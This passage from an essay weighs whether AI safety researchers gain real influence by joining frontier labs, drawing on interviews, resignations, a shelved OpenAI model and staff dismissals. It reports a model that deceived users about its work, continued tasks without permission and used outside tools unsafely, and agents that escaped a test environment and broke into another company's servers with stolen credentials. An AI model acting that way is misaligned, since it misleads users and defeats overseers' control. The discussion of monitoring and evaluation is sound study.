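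Much of what is publicly known about influence inside DeepMind comes from such interviews. Nanda's warning is mainly about omissions, so it is not a strong reason to doubt what he did say about how techniques get adopted. But readers can infer little from what he left out. He did not describe a case in which executives overruled the safety team, and a careful employee might not have mentioned one even if it had happened. Shah said that he spoke only for himself, but he works for the same company and probably faces similar limits. Unflattering admissions, such as the lack of a veto, deserve more trust than praise for the company's leaders, as do claims that can be checked elsewhere, such as the use of probes in Gemini.

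Soares found the arrangement hard to accept. He imagined a researcher mentioning in a friendly aside that the situation is crazy and that stopping would be better, then discussing the technical work. If a company withdrew permission to speak because of that, he would call it "alignmentwashing", his word for safetywashing that uses alignment research. He thought the researcher could then probably do more good elsewhere, and should leave and say why. He cited Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and criticised it publicly.

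Besides his complaints about interviews, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* relays similar claims by unnamed people that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such as job losses. Restrictions on research are more serious than restrictions on podcasts, because Nanda's kind of adviser depends on evidence.

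Nanda thought Soares was reading too much into a press policy. The staff who approve interviews protect the company's image and don't decide which safeguards go into a model, and the executives who could overrule them are very busy. A strict press policy is therefore weak evidence of whether the company will listen on safety. Soares accepted that large companies are inconsistent in this way, but saw it as an opportunity. A researcher who received a warning could challenge it, explain why this subject was different, and find out what senior people decided. This seems a fair test, although the researcher bears the risk.

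Shah told 80,000 Hours that when outsiders reward companies for appearing committed to safety, he has to spend effort on saying things that will appease them, and can speak less frankly about what he thinks matters. He was objecting to demands for displays of concern that take a lot of effort, whereas Soares was asking for an honest opinion, which takes the company much less.

### Looking like troublemakers

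Nanda was concerned that outspoken remarks could lead senior figures to see safety researchers in general as "radical troublemakers" and stop listening to them, including those who had said nothing. He was not as worried that a lab would fire somebody for a single outspoken remark, because that would risk creating a martyr.

When another commenter asked how likely this was, Nanda said it was a matter of degree and had surely happened to some extent already. He pointed to the several waves of safety staff who had left OpenAI and to what people perceived as an attempted coup there, and he was sure that leaders at other labs had noticed. He did not mean significant retaliation, only that leaders at most organisations that care about their image would prefer employees not to speak out. The commenter took this as evidence against expecting much influence from inside Nanda's lab. That may go too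 far, but if executives' trust is so easily lost over public remarks, an adviser might also lose it by making an unwelcome recommendation about a launch.

A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind, apparently Richard Ngo, wrote that he used to agree with Nanda but now agreed with Soares. Ngo joined OpenAI in 2021 and later resigned. According to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, he told colleagues that he found it harder to trust that his work there would benefit the world in the long term.

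The commenter had come to see fear of bad publicity as a kind of herd behaviour, in which very few people act on their own view of what is harmful to say and almost everyone watches what others consider acceptable. Someone who keeps quiet to protect their influence gives others another reason to do the same, which may strengthen the taboo they were trying to get around. While at OpenAI he had felt a vague fear of speaking publicly, even during a period when he hardly cared whether he stayed. He suggested that employees look for things to say that a company could not punish without clearly acting unjustly, since even being fired would then help their cause.

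Nanda called public statements "a weird distraction" for most safety staff, who have no public profile and whose colleagues don't track what they say outside the company. A frank comment in a company-wide chat channel would be more visible to those colleagues and less risky. This is a good argument if the aim is to change the lab, but an internal comment doesn't inform policymakers.

As evidence, the former employee had pointed to Washington, where he thought the shift in opinion after ChatGPT came out in late 2022 had swept away years of quiet influence. Another commenter asked in what sense that influence had been swept away. Opinion shifted after the public could see for itself what AI could do, which is evidence that demonstrations change minds but little evidence about the effect of brave individuals. The commenter thought a change in the debate caused by the open letters of 2023, one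 calling for a pause and another warning of extinction, would be better evidence. They believed the extinction letter had a good deal of impact but did not know how much.

The Washington example is therefore weak support for speaking out, and it is consistent with Shah's survey about what changes minds. Public statements may still be useful, because people who have just been startled by a new model may look to experts to explain what it means. Speaking too early is also risky. One person in the discussion had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and now thought it somewhat premature, because early calls can use up political will that a later pause would need.

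How much speaking frankly harms a researcher seems to depend on the lab. Someone who works on capabilities at Anthropic wrote in the same discussion that a decades-long worldwide moratorium would be a substantial improvement on the present course. They regularly said such things inside the company and found that it did them little harm, though they did not expect the same at other labs.

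## Whether insider influence is a good reason to join a lab

Someone with a job offer from a lab has to judge how much influence the job would bring before having any of it. The argument for accepting runs roughly as follows:

1. Safety methods reduce risk only if somebody applies them where the models are built.
2. People inside a lab know what its product teams, code and launch dates will allow, and outsiders mostly don't.
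3. Good evidence or finished code can change some of the lab's decisions.
4. The person with the offer would do more good in the job than whoever the lab would hire instead.

The argument also holds only if the job would not do more harm than good by helping the lab build dangerous models sooner. Some critics could accept all four points and still reject the conclusion because they think it would.

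People inside Google had to install the Gemini probes, which shows why access matters. Shah, who heads a company safety team, thinks such teams are probably the biggest technical force for safety. His position means he knows the work well but is not neutral. In January 2025, a researcher about to join a frontier lab's safety team published a list of reasons for and against joining. One reason for joining was that an employee has managers whose job includes persuading other teams to use the work. But the researcher also observed that most promising lines of safety research began outside the labs, which adopted them later. Working inside a lab therefore seems to matter more for applying methods than for inventing them.

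### The runner-up

The same researcher thought that many more people wanted these jobs than the labs could hire, but did not know how much worse the next candidate would be. Even a candidate who is clearly better than the runner-up may do more good by declining. Suppose the candidate would do 10 units of useful safety work a year at the lab and 6 elsewhere, while the runner-up would do 9 at the lab and 3 elsewhere. Together they would do 13 units a year if the candidate accepts and 15 if the candidate declines.

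The numbers are invented, and the answer depends on them. If nobody would pay either person to work on safety elsewhere, accepting gives 10 units and declining gives 9. One commenter on the list thought the real situation was close to this because money for independent safety research was scarce, and also expected the runner-up to care less about safety. If the lab is short of good people and would hire both, the total rises to 19.

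Technical people may underestimate what they could do elsewhere. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that they tend to assume they should do technical safety research. He considers it a good path but thinks the world also needs civil servants, politicians, journalists and economists who understand AI.

### Karnofsky's case for Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025. He told Wiblin that July that he was not neutral because he is married to Anthropic's president and co-founder. The marriage gives him a large financial stake in the company. It also meant that nobody would have seen him as independent at a non-profit, so he gave up less by joining than most people would. He does not think everyone who wants to work on AI safety should work at Anthropic.

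Karnofsky described three ways a competitive lab can reduce risk. It can develop safety measures that are cheap and practical enough for other companies to copy. If a reputation for responsibility helps it recruit better staff, its rivals have a reason to compete on safety too. Whatever its rivals do, it can also tell the public how its models behave in tests and in use. He thinks a company with the most powerful or most popular models is much better placed to do all three.

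Nanda's researchers have to persuade the rest of their own company, whereas Karnofsky is mainly concerned with what the company can get others to do. An employee who helps with that may not need to change any executive's mind, but does need the company to stay both competitive and careful. A few years earlier, Karnofsky had not been sure a company could do both. He now thought Anthropic was managing it, but warned that it might not last. Seven months later Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and one executive gave competitors' progress as a reason, so rivals can evidently also make a careful lab less strict.

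His model for cheap safety measures comes from animal welfare. Campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy asked food companies to pledge to use only cage-free eggs, and many agreed quickly, sometimes after a handful of protesters turned up. He put compliance at about 50%, maybe more, and considered this the funder's most successful programme. It worked because the change cost companies little and helped the animals more than trivially. He would like people to work out similar standards for AI. The example is good evidence for cheap measures but weaker evidence for joining a company, because outsiders won the pledges.

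### Sounding the alarm

Some people hope that an employee could warn the public if a lab came close to building something catastrophic. Joe Rogero, who advises software engineers never to work at a frontier lab, doubts this would work, for three reasons. Labs worry about leaks, so he expects them to reserve the most important information for senior staff. An employee can usually go public only once, because the lab can move a whistleblower away from sensitive work even if the law prevents it from firing them. And there may be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious to outsiders, so the employee may keep waiting for better evidence until it is too late.

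These are strong objections to taking a junior job mainly to blow the whistle. They matter less for warnings inside the company, because an employee can repeat those, and a safety framework can make the signal clearer by specifying in advance which test result should cause alarm. They hardly apply to getting a safeguard into a product, because a researcher can propose a monitor several times, build it without knowing the company's most closely guarded secrets, and measure how well it works.

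Rogero is equally doubtful that an employee could steer a lab's strategy. They would have to reach an influential position, keep an independent mind, push the company against its financial incentives and survive the backlash. He thinks safety-minded people at OpenAI already tried this and failed because of those incentives. Jan Leike left the company in May 2024 after co-leading its *superalignment* team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, Leike said that the company had neglected safety, deprived his team of resources and broken a public promise to give it computing power. If the co-leader of a team that had been publicly promised computing power could not get it, a new recruit should not count on doing better. The case also shows that a lab's strategy affects its technical safety work, since a team without computing power has little to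 offer the people who build the product.

In 2024, the organisation that interviewed Nanda and Shah advised readers that the chance to influence a lab's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job there, though it could be a bonus. It was more positive about jobs aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risks.

### When the safety work succeeds

Rogero's most serious objection is that most safety work at labs, including technical work that goes well, helps them keep building more powerful models, or gives them an excuse to, without solving the hard problems of alignment. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The technique came out of alignment research and made chatbots much easier to sell.

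Karnofsky argues that careful people would not stop the race by staying away. He thinks many of those involved don't believe in the risks or don't want to slow down, and would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew. He therefore rejects the common picture that every company wants to slow down and speeds up only because of the others. If everyone who shared his worries avoided AI companies, he expects progress would slow slightly. He would like slower progress, all else equal, but thinks slowing it this way would make the world less safe.

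Karnofsky concedes that safety-minded staff speed up AI development a little, but disagrees with Rogero about whether they do enough good to make up for it. Neither side has measured this. The answer probably varies by job. Someone who trains larger models adds more to the speed, and less to safety, than someone who tests whether a monitor can catch sabotage, so Karnofsky's argument is easier to accept for the second person.

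### Who changes whom

Holly Elmore, of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that money and status will change the employee more than the employee changes the company. If she is right, people will overestimate their influence before they join and will not notice losing their independence afterwards.

Nanda's experience somewhat supports her view. He said he finds it a bit hard to hold a very different view from the people around him and has to make an active effort to do so. The researcher who wrote the January list also expected that working at a lab would change their views, perhaps too slowly for them to notice, but pointed out that the new views could be more accurate if people at the lab understood the subject better. That is possible, but an employee whose views changed because of salary and friendships will also feel persuaded by the arguments.

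Someone who replied to a discussion of Elmore's argument suggested that employees could live well below a lab salary, keep enough friends outside the company, and state publicly beforehand what would make them reconsider or leave. Nobody seems to have tested whether these precautions help, but they take little effort. We know from resignations such as Leike's that some people keep their views, but not how many others quietly lose them.

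This objection weakens the case for steering much more than the case for technical work. An adviser on launches is useful because of their judgement of risk, and that judgement may have shifted. A classifier that catches cyberattacks will keep catching them even if its author's views change. But a researcher whose views have changed may choose less important problems.

Even when employees keep their judgement, a lab can safetywash by using their research to look careful while ignoring what they found. In the discussion of the January list, one person replied that a company can buy goodwill more cheaply than by funding work on human extinction, which most people find strange. Another pointed out that the people who take extinction seriously include talented engineers whom the labs want to hire. Karnofsky also lists better recruitment as a reward for responsibility. But a company gets that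 reward for appearing responsible, so the reward encourages real safety work only if recruits can tell the difference. A safeguard already running in a product is easier to check than a research programme, so technical adoption protects better against safetywashing.

A new employee may also have little choice over what to research. The January list predicted that most people at a lab would have their impact by speeding up an existing line of work. This matters little to an engineer who likes Shah's plan of getting obvious improvements into the product, but it matters a lot to somebody with an unusual idea. Beth Barnes, whose doubts about steering labs Wiblin had put to Nanda, thought some kinds of work might be easier outside a lab for this reason.

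### Joining a less careful lab

Nanda advises that caring about safety is not enough without a plan. That advice is harder to follow at a lab with few senior safety researchers to support. Wiblin asked him whether someone might still have more impact at such a lab, as one of the few employees who cared about safety.

A safety researcher who joins a lab with little interest in safety is more likely to do useful work that wouldn't otherwise happen, but the lab is also less likely to adopt it. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he wants every frontier lab to have an excellent safety team, whatever its leaders believe. He thinks certain people could have a big impact at the less interested labs, but that many would have little. At those labs, too, he would start with work that also improves the product, such as chain-of-thought monitoring.

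Nanda looks for four traits in someone considering such a job. They should have experience of getting things done in organisations, and be able to notice opportunities and create their own. They should be comfortable working with people with whom they disagree about important things, because he thinks somebody who has to grit their teeth every day will burn out sooner and be a worse diplomat. They should also be very good at thinking independently, and he thinks anyone who finds this as hard as he does, or harder, probably shouldn't take the job.

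This last condition turns much of Elmore's objection into a test that people can apply before they join. But people who are easily influenced may also be poor judges of this in themselves, so asking their former colleagues would probably be more reliable.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* for The Wall Street Journal that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. He described the decision as a rare case of a major developer abandoning a new model for such reasons.

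Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. However, it was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes Jain as saying that development should be safe inside the company as well as after release.

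Internal tests found a problem, researchers raised it, and the company gave up a model it could have sold. This is better evidence that lab decisions are open to influence than anything Nanda or Shah offered, since neither named a launch that safety staff had stopped. It is also evidence against Rogero's view that the matter was settled at OpenAI years ago.

But stopping the model was also largely in OpenAI's commercial interest. Customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions. OpenAI also had a particular reason to avoid another embarrassment, because its agents had broken into another company's servers in July. The case therefore doesn't show what executives would do about a danger that customers could not see and that had not yet caused an incident. Researchers helped to stop one model, but the delay was short and didn't slow the race much. OpenAI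 said it would concentrate on making future, more capable models safer, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

The case also does not show how much one more safety researcher would have mattered. Zeff does not identify the researchers who raised the concerns, and the same tests might have given the same results no matter who ran them. The decision is most encouraging for people who want to build and run such tests, because a company can act on a bad result only if someone has run the test.

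### Three dismissals

Three days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dismissals followed the July incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in search of information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

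OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not describe the violations or connect them with METR.

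The three gave their own account in a letter published on 8 October and in separate posts. Korbak said the company told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang, a programme manager, said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that advanced models can still be monitored, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. All three denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of an Astra model to The Information, a technology news site.

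The two accounts differ over motive more than over events. Korbak doesn't deny talking to METR, and Wang doesn't deny having access to the email account. Outsiders don't know what Korbak told METR, which rules the company thinks he broke, whether Wang used her access improperly, or whether OpenAI would have treated staff outside safety the same way. Without those facts, they can't tell whether this was ordinary discipline, retaliation or some of both.

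The uncertainty is a problem for insider influence. Wang warned that remaining staff would conclude that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups could be next, without learning why. OpenAI rejects that reading, but employees who don't know what is prohibited will probably avoid some things that are allowed, even if the company had good grounds for its decision. A person can also lose years of accumulated influence in one meeting. Nanda's adviser depends on the trust of senior people, and the head of safety told Korbak that this trust had gone.

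The damage to technical work is less direct, because a dismissed researcher's code and tests can stay in the product. Technical staff seem most exposed when their safety work depends on sharing information with outsiders, as Korbak's did. A candidate for such a job could reasonably ask for written rules on what they may share and who approves it.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In their letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify dropping METR or giving outside auditors much less access. They urged the company to keep its promise to embed such auditors. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each to work within an agreed scope. This showed that OpenAI had not dropped METR, but not how much the evaluators would be able to see. In October, Anthropic had announced that it had given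 six METR staff access similar to that of employees.

These evaluators can learn a lot about a lab from the inside without depending on it for promotion. Anthropic cannot veto the METR team's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. Someone who mainly wants to find out whether a lab's safety claims are true, and to tell outsiders, may now do better working for an evaluator than for the lab.

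The evaluators' independence is limited because they need the company's permission to be there, and an evaluator that expects to lose access may become as cautious as an employee who fears for their job. They are also poorly placed to write a safeguard, reduce the resources it needs and hand it to the product team, as Nanda's colleagues do. Someone who wants to do that work still has a strong reason to join a lab.
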